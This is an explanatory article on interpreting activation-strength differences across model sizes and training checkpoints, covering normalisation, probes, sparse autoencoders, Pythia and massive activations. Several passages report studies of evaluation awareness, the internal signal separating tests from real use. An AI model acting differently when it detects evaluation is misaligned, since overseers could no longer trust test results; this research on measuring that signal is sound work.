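# Interpreting differences in activation strength across model scales and training checkpoints

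## Activations, checkpoints and the inference from a difference to a mechanism

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A language model computes many activations for every sentence, and anyone who has the model's weights can record them all. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often run the same text through a small model and a large one, or through the same model early and late in its training, and look for activations that differ in strength. From the difference they infer something about mechanism, for example that the larger model represents a concept more strongly or has started to use it. The reliability of that inference depends on where the activations come from.

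### How a transformer computes its activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The model's width is the number of coordinates in this vector, and its depth is the number of layers.

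Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives the standard layout, with $h_l$ for the stream that enters layer $l$:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \quad m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \quad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

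Each layer's contribution is therefore the difference between two successive states, $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same $h_l$, but they add the results to the stream in the same way. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

In its usual version, the Norm step subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as $((z-\mu)/\sigma)\odot\gamma+\beta$. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, but modern ones normalise the input. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points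 out that this leaves the residual stream itself unnormalised, and its length grows with depth as each layer adds to it.

Training starts from random weights. At each step the developers feed the network a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. It is a complete working model, so a researcher can run the same sentence through the network as it was after 1,000 steps and after 100,000.

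### The Pythia models

For most model families, developers release only the final weights, or a few checkpoints with no record of which data the model had been trained on by then. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite to fill that gap. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on the same public text in the same order. The suite now has ten sizes, starting at 14 million parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps until training ends at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run about 300 billion. By the group's count in 2023, the next best public suite, GPT-Neo, offered 30 checkpoints, and OPT offered two.

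Much of the work on training and scale uses Pythia because its checkpoints at the same step were trained on exactly the same text, whatever the model's size. Biderman and colleagues also kept design decisions constant across sizes, even where they expected a choice to hurt the smaller models.

The control is not perfect, though, because small and large Pythia models differ in at least width, depth and learning rate. Width and depth do not always increase together. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, while the 1-billion model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, falls from 0.001 in the 70-million model to 0.00012 in the largest.

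Differences between models can also arise by chance. A random seed fixes a model's starting weights and the contents of its batches, and the original suite has only one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine more seeds for each of the five smallest sizes. Overall accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, apart from two outlying runs at 410 million parameters. But runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There are no extra seeds above 410 million parameters, so we don't know how much of a gap between the 1.4-billion and 12-billion models a rerun would reproduce.

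### What researchers measure

"Activation strength" can mean several quantities, which do not always change together. An example uses two activation vectors, $h = (3, 4, 0)$ and $g = (0, 0, 5)$.

The activation norm is the length of the whole vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 5 for both.

The second option is to measure the size of one coordinate, such as the largest, which is 4 in $h$ and 5 in $g$. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks a version of this across Pythia's checkpoints, the largest entry in a layer divided by the median entry. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do matter in practice, although in theory the network could spread the same information over any set of axes. It provisionally attributes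 this to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, because the optimiser rescales each coordinate separately.

The third option is the strength of one feature, a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent some property of the input. If $u$ is a unit vector in that direction, the strength is the projection $u \cdot h$. For $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the strength is 5 for $h$ and 0 for $g$, although $h$ and $g$ have the same length.

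Most claims about concepts rest on feature strength, and somebody has to find the direction first. One way is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the method's heyday in language research to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether things like syntactic category or sentence length could be read off a given layer. The simplest version needs no training at all. Collect the activations for inputs that have the property and for inputs that lack it, subtract one mean from the other, and scale the result to length one:

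$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = v \cdot h$$

Researchers then usually grade the probe on new inputs by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75; guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. A trained probe can also learn the task on its own, whatever the model encodes, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend baselines such as control tasks, in which the researcher randomises the labels and checks how well the probe does anyway.

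A probe looks for a property that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

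The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a raw score for the activation $x$. The top-k step keeps the $k$ largest scores as the feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$, whose columns are the feature directions, multiplies each direction by its feature activation, then adds the results and a constant $b$ to reconstruct $x$. The loss is the squared distance between $x$ and the reconstruction. With four features, $k = 2$ and raw scores of 5, 0.3, 2 and 1, the feature activations are 5, 0, 2 and 0, so the reconstruction is five times the first direction plus twice the third, plus $b$. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They rescaled every activation to length one before encoding, so their feature activations describe a vector's composition but not its original length.

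### From a difference to a conclusion

The most common conclusion is that one model represents a concept more strongly. For example, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied evaluation awareness, the information inside a model that separates a test from ordinary use. They built mean-difference probes for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, found that the best AUROC rose with size, and concluded that larger models are better at detecting tests. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) reasoned similarly from SAE features. The share of their labelled concepts that became active in Pythia rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million, and they suggested that a model needs a certain capacity to store such concepts.

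Another conclusion is that the same concept is computed in a different part of the network. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that the evaluation probe worked best at 96–97% of the way through the network in two small Qwen 2.5 models and at 2–3% in two large ones. Manek also tested the claim about strength on more sizes per family, and the results did not support it. The best AUROC rose and then fell with model size in Qwen 2.5, and in Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

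The most ambitious conclusion to draw from a stronger activation is that the model relies more on the feature or component being measured. *CircuitLens* (2026), a method for choosing training problems, treats the norm of an attention head's output as a direct measure of how much information the head contributes. It compares problems rather than models, but it makes the same inference that a component with a larger output contributes more.

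Written out, the inference from a difference in activations to a difference in mechanism has four premises:

1. The researcher has measured the same thing in both models.
2. The units are comparable.
3. The two models received equivalent inputs.
4. The measured quantity matters to the output.

Claims about strength or location need premises 1 to 3, and claims about reliance also need premise 4. All four premises are plausible, but each is false in at least one documented case.

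### Where the premises fail

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. As Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Researchers can match heads by what they do, when in training they appear, or their position in the network, and these criteria can give different matches. Trott tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token across several seeds of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in nearly all the models, but their position varied a good deal between seeds and more between sizes.

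SAE features are even harder to match. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random initialization. They ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a nearly parallel direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In five models, three of them from Pythia, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Delisle and Tan attribute the mismatch to massive activations, single coordinates so large that one direction carries nearly all the variance. A top-k autoencoder can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run learns its own combination.

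If a researcher trains one autoencoder per checkpoint and a prominent feature of the late checkpoint is missing from the early one, the model may not have changed in that respect. Delisle and Tan partly fixed this problem by removing the dominant direction from the autoencoder's input. At least 73% of the top 50 features then recurred in the affected models, but across the whole dictionary the shared proportion was still between 44% and 68%. Crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on several models at once, are meant to avoid the need to match features between separate autoencoders.

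The size of the residual stream is a poor unit for comparing how strongly models represent something. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, measured the stream's average norm at five layers in three model families. Layer for layer, the norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama. These ratios don't measure how strongly the models represent numbers, because every block normalises its input before using it. The stream's overall size is therefore, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) puts it, "close to free in the forward direction". Comparisons between layers of one model have the same problem, since the norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama over the same five layers.

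Two chat models can get the same question but different inputs, because developers write their own templates, which add fixed tokens around the user's message. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, under three templates with the same weights, and the default template gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than the others. They read this as a sign that the default template suits the model best, which may well be right, but it also means that part of any gap between two chat models could come from their templates.

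Input length creates a simpler version of the same difficulty. *CircuitLens* computes a raw score by taking each head's largest output norm across a problem's tokens and averaging over heads. This score correlates with problem length at 0.568, presumably because a maximum over more tokens has more chances to be large. After regressing out the logarithm of length, the correlation drops to 0.013. The same artefact could affect comparisons between model families, because different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Comparisons within Pythia avoid this because all its models share a tokeniser.

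Ferrando and colleagues note that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, but is not evidence that the model uses the information. In Manek's study, Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest evaluation probe, with an AUROC of 0.873. When asked directly whether a text came from a test or from real use, the model was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. It gave a usable answer on only 60% of the items, so some of the gap may come from trouble following instructions. Gemma 2 2B had a weaker probe, with an AUROC of 0.756, but answered correctly 77% of the time.

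In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on older recurrent networks recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task the network had learned. Networks with smaller representations held less of this incidental information, although they did the main task equally well. If transformers behave the same way, a probe's AUROC could rise with model size even if no model in the series used the property. To find out whether the models use it, a researcher would have to change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

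## Units of measurement: why raw activation sizes are not comparable

The residual stream has no fixed unit. If every number in it were ten times larger, a standard transformer would still make the same predictions.

### A rescaling that changes nothing

Many current models normalise each block's input with RMSNorm, a simpler Norm step that skips the subtraction of the mean. It divides a vector by its root mean square (rms), the square root of the average squared coordinate, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_j$. With $d$ for the width:

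$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k h_k^2} = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Ignoring the gain, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4), whose rms is 3.54, into (0.85, 1.13). It turns (30, 40) into the same vector because the rms is also ten times larger. In general, $\text{Norm}(ch) = \text{Norm}(h)$ for any positive $c$. This also holds for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean.

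Now suppose we multiply everything the model writes to the stream by $c$, that is, the token's embedding and the output of every attention and MLP block.

1. The stream starts at $c\,h_0$ instead of $h_0$.
2. The first block normalises its input and gets $\text{Norm}(c\,h_0) = \text{Norm}(h_0)$, so it computes the same output $F_0$ as before. With the multiplier, the stream becomes $c\,h_0 + c\,F_0 = c\,h_1$.
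3. Each later block repeats this step, so the stream that enters layer $l$ is $c\,h_l$.
4. The model normalises the stream once more before it scores the vocabulary. $\text{Norm}(c\,h_L)$ equals $\text{Norm}(h_L)$, so every score and probability stays the same.

A developer could scale a finished model's residual-stream activations by $c$ by multiplying the embedding matrix and the last matrix and bias of every block by $c$. (If the model reuses the embedding matrix to score the vocabulary, the final gain must also be divided by $c$.) The original and rescaled weights define the same function, so the prediction error is the same for both and does not push training towards either one. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the normalisation symmetry.

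The symmetry only covers a factor that all writes share. If the stream is larger at one layer and later writes stay the same size, those writes turn it less. A write of norm 10, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of norm 20 by about 27 degrees and a stream of norm 100 by about 6. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the block can't correct for this, because normalisation has removed the stream's size from its input. So within a single model, the norm does indicate how hard it is for later layers to change the vector's direction.

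Activation size also affects training. The gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the weights, shrinks in proportion to 1/rms as it passes back through a normalisation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tested this directly by removing individual large coordinates, which changed both the gradient and the rms but left their product almost constant. Two models that compute the same function at different scales may therefore diverge if training continues.

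### Designs that also normalise after a block

The original transformer normalises after each addition, an update that *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) writes as $x_{l+1} = \text{LN}(x_l + F(x_l))$, where LN is the version of Norm that subtracts the mean. This resets the stream's size after every block to a value that depends on the learned gains, so size can't build up over depth. The next block doesn't normalise the stream before using it, so multiplying the stream by $c$ would multiply the raw attention scores by $c^2$ and change the output.

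Other models use a "sandwich" design, which normalises each block's input and output, but not the sum: $h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(h_l)))$. The stream is still a running total, so the argument about $c$ still applies, with the multiplier now on the output gains. Its norm also grows with depth, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. Beam's developers counter this growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of writes so far. RMSNorm removes constant factors, so the blocks receive essentially the same inputs as without the division. After 100 writes, the recorded norm would be a tenth as large, in a model that computes the same thing.

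Some newer designs give the size a fixed meaning. Figliolia and Millidge keep the stream's direction at a constant length and store its size as a separate number, which multiplies the vocabulary scores at the end, so a larger size makes the predictions sharper. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes a normalised transformer in which every state of the stream has length one, so a projection is already a share of the norm.

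### Growth with depth

In models that only normalise inputs, the residual stream norm usually rises from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which compounds to almost a factor of five. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report a much steeper rise in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so either the layer number or the model name is probably wrong. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, however, Heimersheim and Turner saw the norm fall over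 part of the depth.

Part of the growth is just geometry. When a block adds a write $f$ to the stream $h$,

$$\lVert h + f \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\,h \cdot f + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

A write to the residual stream increases the stream's norm unless it points against the stream. A hundred writes of norm 1 produce a stream of norm 10 if they are all at right angles to each other, and of norm 100 if they all point in the same direction. Franke and colleagues derive that the norm grows with the square root of the number of writes when the writes are independent. Figliolia and Millidge add that early in training the writes tend to align with the embedding, which pushes the growth closer to linear.

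Neither case gives constant percentage growth per layer, which requires the writes to grow in proportion to the stream. A block can't do this just by passing on a larger input, because its inputs are normalised. Heimersheim and Turner therefore looked for the cause in GPT2-XL's weights. They found that the matrices attention heads use to transform what they copy grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. They also fed normalised random vectors to the MLPs, and the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. This suggests that much of the growth is in the weights, but the explanation is incomplete because the random inputs produced considerably larger outputs than real text did.

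Explanations of why training would produce such weights are more speculative. Heimersheim and Turner's preferred guess is that a block can't easily delete old information, because it would have to write the exact negative without knowing the stream's scale. Writing new information at a slightly larger scale has a similar effect, because the old information becomes relatively smaller. Franke and colleagues argue that later layers have to write larger outputs to have much effect, and suspect that the learned gains provide the extra size.

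Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, propose that the growth encodes depth. In 16 pretrained models, the gains in front of the MLPs grew with depth and also rotated, by about 143 degrees in total in LLaMA-2 7B. It isn't obvious why a model would need such a code, since every block already has its own weights, and Franke and colleagues would also expect growing gains. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream in Srivastava and Kanan's modified design has 4 to 100 times the variance of the standard one, and the design reached a lower loss. Figliolia and Millidge's design also reached a lower loss than its baseline, with norms up to 120 times smaller. Better models can have larger or smaller norms than standard ones, so the norm is a poor indicator of quality.

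### Drift during training and across widths

Velikanov and colleagues observed drift along the normalisation symmetry directly. They trained 12-layer models that combine attention with recurrent layers, at widths from 128 to 4,096, with a learned multiplier on each weight matrix. The norms of the attention and MLP outputs kept growing late in training, and each width had its own offset. These norms are per-coordinate averages, so the offsets are not just a result of wider vectors having more coordinates. The size of the vocabulary scores, which does affect the predictions, levelled off at about the same value for every width.

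The learned multipliers make this a favourable setting for drift. In ordinary models, Velikanov and colleagues argue, weight decay largely fixes the scale. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Noise in the gradients pushes the weights outwards, the decay pulls them back, and the two forces balance at a typical weight size of

$$\lVert W \rVert \propto \sqrt{\eta / \lambda}$$

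where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The scale is then stable, but it depends on training settings rather than on anything the model has learned. Pythia's learning rate is about eight times lower in the largest model than in the smallest, and its weight decay is 0.01. If its weights reached this balance, the typical weight would be about 2.9 times smaller in the 12-billion model than in the 70-million one, whatever either of them represents.

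The same applies to checkpoints of one model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes an experiment that continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation scale. The median coordinate size kept rising without weight decay, but with weight decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined on its usual schedule. If a feature's raw projection shrinks by 15% between two late checkpoints, the change may just reflect this trend.

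### Maximal-update parametrisation

Developers want to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, so they have a reason to control how activations change with width. Yang and Hu introduced a set of rules for this, called maximal-update parametrisation (μP), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). The rules set the starting weights and learning rate of each matrix as functions of width. The conditions behind them, listed in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), are that the activations at the start of training and the output and features during training must not grow or shrink with width.

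When a matrix multiplies a vector, each output coordinate is a sum over $d$ input coordinates. With random starting weights, the terms partly cancel and the sum grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the variance of the starting weights in hidden layers has to fall like $1/d$ to keep the outputs the same size. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) gives this scaling, along with $1/d^2$ for the output matrix. Training updates line up with the inputs, so their terms add instead of cancelling and the sum grows like $d$. The usual recipe therefore lowers the learning rate of hidden matrices in proportion to $1/d$.

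To test a μP implementation, developers run a coordinate check. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to train for 10 steps at five widths from 128 to 2,048 with five seeds, and to record the mean absolute activation in each layer. If μP is working, the curves for the five widths overlap. In that study, hidden activations instead differed by a median factor of 2.78 across widths, although the vocabulary scores stayed comparable, presumably because the normalisation layers absorbed most of the difference. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) reports a check that passed, in which the rms followed a single curve at all five widths over 20 steps.

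A passed check is useful, but it covers only the first few steps, and Velikanov and colleagues show how the result can break down later. If the learning rate falls like $1/d$ and weight decay stays constant, the balance above makes the weights too large for their width, and a layer's typical output coordinate ends up growing like $\sqrt{d}$. Scaling the weight decay with width as well fixes this. Small widths can also mislead. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) gives an example of a three-layer network in which the predicted scaling would only become visible at a width of around 10 million, unless the last layer starts at zero. Even when μP works perfectly, it keeps the typical coordinate constant, not the norm. The norm is $\sqrt{d}$ times the rms, so it still doubles whenever the width quadruples.

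### One feature in two models

Suppose a researcher has found a unit direction for the same concept in each of two models. Model A has width 1,024, an activation norm of 100 and a projection of 4 onto its direction. Model B has width 4,096, a norm of 200 and a projection of 8. Is the feature stronger in B?

The raw projection doubles from 4 in A to 8 in B, but the activation norm also doubles, from 100 to 200. The projection is therefore 4% of the norm in both.

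The researcher can also compare the feature with a random direction. The squared projections of $h$ onto $d$ perpendicular unit directions add up to $\lVert h \rVert^2$, so the squared projection onto a random direction averages $\lVert h \rVert^2/d$. Positive and negative projections are equally likely, so the mean projection is zero and the standard deviation is $\lVert h \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which is 100/32 = 3.125 in A and 200/64 = 3.125 in B. The feature's projection is therefore 1.28 standard deviations in A and 2.56 in B. About one random direction in ten would have a projection as large as the feature's in A, compared with about one in 190 in B.

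| Unit | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 4 | 8 | How large a vector would remove the feature from this model's stream? |
| Share of the norm | 4% | 4% | How much of the activation's length lies along the feature? |
| Multiple of a random direction's standard deviation | 1.28 | 2.56 | How far does the feature stand out from chance overlap? |

The standard deviation of the projection onto a random direction, $\lVert h \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, equals the rms of the activation, which RMSNorm divides by. So 1.28 and 2.56 are the projections after normalisation but before the learned gains, and they are closer to what the next block receives than the values in either of the other units. Dividing them by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the share of the norm.

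So whether B represents the concept "more strongly" depends on the question. The two activations have the same mixture of content, but a block in B can pick the feature out from random background more easily. That advantage comes entirely from B's extra width, and it exists only if the rest of the activation spreads over that width. If the activations in both models effectively occupied the same number of dimensions, say 100, and the comparison directions came from within those dimensions, the standard deviations would be 10 and 20, and the feature would score 0.4 in both models.

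Activations typically vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, so a direction drawn at random from the whole space is often too weak a baseline. Directions found by the same method as the feature, but with shuffled labels, make a better baseline because they tend to follow the activations' actual spread.

### Where the other corrections break

Dividing a projection by the activation's norm gives the cosine between the activation and the feature direction. This removes the arbitrary scale, and some evidence suggests that little is lost. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found in 18 models that behaviour depended on the direction of activations rather than their magnitude, and confirmed that norms cluster around a typical value, as the geometry of high-dimensional spaces predicts. Raw projections and cosines should therefore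 mostly rank inputs the same way within one layer of one model, and the choice of unit matters mainly when comparing layers, checkpoints or models.

Researchers also use the cosine to compare two activations, but a component shared by all activations can hide the differences. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) subtracts each layer's mean over the data set before comparing adjacent layers. The result then depends on the data set, and the blocks receive the vectors with the mean included. Subtracting the mean also removes most of any feature that is active on nearly all of the text.

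Cosines can also reflect trivial properties of the text. Liu and colleagues compared the final-token activations of 450 prompts with and without a closing question mark. With the question mark, the similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the layers, and without it, it rose from 0.0 to 0.6. This is probably because prompts that end in the same token start from the same embedding. Two models whose tokenisers split the ending differently could produce a similar contrast.

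To compute a z-score, subtract the feature's mean on a reference text from the projection and divide by the feature's standard deviation on that text. This cancels both the model's overall scale and any constant offset. The result measures how unusual a value is for that model, which can change even when the feature's strength does not. Suppose a feature has the value 10 whenever it is active and 0 otherwise. If it is active on 1 token in 1,000, an active token has a z-score of about 32. If a later checkpoint activates it on 1 token in 100, still at a value of 10, the z-score drops to about 10. A researcher who looked only at z-scores would conclude that the feature had weakened, when it had only become active on more tokens.

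A few huge coordinates can distort any unit that contains the norm. Suppose that a single coordinate of model A's activation has the value 95, and that the feature has no component along it. The other 1,023 coordinates have a combined norm of 31.2. The feature is 12.8% of that norm instead of 4% of the full norm, and it scores 4.1 against random directions instead of 1.28. Both scores are legitimate. The 1.28 reflects what the next block receives, because RMSNorm includes the large coordinate in its divisor, while the 4.1 compares the feature with the other coordinates. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation rises with parameter count in most model families, so the distortion could differ between the models being compared.

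The first token of a text often has the same problem on a larger scale. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a norm of about 594 for the start marker at layer 5 of Llama-3.2-3B, identical for all eight prompts and around 14 times the typical norm at later positions. One such token raises the mean norm of a 20-token prompt by 65%, but that of a 200-token prompt by only 6.5%, so average norms depend on prompt length. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), leaving out the first token changed Llama-3.1-8B's gap to a reference value from 24% to 41%, which put the model in the same group as OLMo-2 and Qwen3.5.

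The usual fix is to exclude these tokens. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), which follows Pythia-1.4B through its checkpoints, drops the first 16 positions and the last one, and then any token whose norm exceeds 8 times the median. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a fixed rule can remove different numbers of tokens at different checkpoints, so it helps to report the number removed at each.

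## Extreme activations across model sizes and training

A few coordinates of the residual stream can be so large that researchers exclude whole tokens from their averages to avoid them. These massive activations tend to be larger in bigger models and change over training, so a researcher could easily interpret them as a sign of what a model has learned. Several groups have worked out in some detail what produces them, which makes them a good case for testing that interpretation.

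### A threshold that misses small models

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation" for a residual stream entry whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median entry at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 entries qualified, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 and at the first token or the first full stop or line break.

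The rule worked for models of that size. In the Pythia suite, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that Pythia-14M also has a few entries far larger than the rest, but its largest entry is well below 100 and only 83 times the median. The ratio is 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. It climbs steeply up to 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again above 6 billion. A researcher who applied the 2024 rule would find no massive activations in Pythia-14M and might wrongly conclude that the mechanism appears only in larger models.

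The cutoff of 100 is also arbitrary, since rescaling the whole stream can move a model across it without changing the model's predictions. A ratio avoids that problem but depends on its denominator. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* reports a peak of 7,968 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the model fails the rule because the median entry at the same token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only about 570. The paper counts 20 of its 24 main checkpoints as passing. That count is probably not exact, since the values listed for two of the passing models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give ratios of about 59 and 740.

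### The Pythia trajectories

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the ratio itself in every layer instead of applying thresholds. They ran ten text samples through at least 37 checkpoints for each of nine Pythia sizes. No model has massive activations at initialisation, so training must produce them. In the middle layers, the ratio rises roughly with the logarithm of training time and is still rising when training ends at step 143,000. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaks within about 60,000 steps and then falls. In Pythia-1B, for example, the ratio peaks early in layers 1 to 3 and layer 16, and keeps rising in layers 4 to 15.

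A single formula fits both shapes, with $t$ for the training step:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

$A$ sets the height of the curve, $K$ sets the level it eventually approaches, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ convert training steps into the rescaled time $x$, and $\lambda$ controls how soon the exponential decay outweighs the logarithmic growth. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak where $\lambda x \log x = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ and $t_0 = 1$, the peak is at $x = 5.73$ (step 47,300) for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at $x = 29.5$ (about step 285,000) for $\lambda = 0.01$. The later peak is at twice the length of Pythia's training run, so a researcher would see only the rise. On this description, a layer whose activations rise steadily may just not have reached its peak before training ended.

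The mean $R^2$, the share of variation over training that the curve explains, is 0.984 over 188 layers. This is good evidence that the trajectories are smooth and similar, but weaker evidence for this particular formula, which has five free parameters per layer and was sometimes fitted to as few as 27 points. The group also has no derivation that would explain the formula's form.

They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's design. This worked well for $K$ (an $R^2$ of 0.847 on held-out layers) and hardly at all for $\gamma$, which controls the timing (an $R^2$ of 0.055). The 188 layers come from only nine models, whose dimensions mostly grow together, so I don't expect the predictions of $K$ to be as accurate for a different design.

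A bigger problem is that the ratio can rise while the large entry shrinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, an October 2026 paper from some of the same researchers, fits the same formula to a 51-million-parameter model with an $R^2$ of 0.999. At layer 5 of that model, the ratio rose throughout training, to about 400. The largest entry peaked near step 20,000 of 40,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster. In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that end up largest also decline mildly after an initial rise. Raw size still grows substantially over the whole run. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed a Pythia-410M model over 56 checkpoints and found that the peak, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320.

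### The survey of 27 open checkpoints

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* covers models that, unlike the Pythia models, don't share a design and a data set. It reports the largest absolute activation anywhere in each of 27 checkpoints, all run on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). These maximums range from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B. They differ much more between model families than between sizes within a family.

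In Qwen2.5, the peak activation rises with model size, from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. Gemma 2 shows no steady trend. Its listed peaks are 2,992 at 2 billion parameters, 1,656 at 9 billion and 157,696 at 27 billion. This irregularity may partly come from differences in which tokens carry the large values. *House of Cards* (2024) found that the smaller Gemma 2 models develop massive activations only when the text includes the beginning-of-sequence marker, a special token that some tokenisers add, whereas the 27-billion model has large values at every token.

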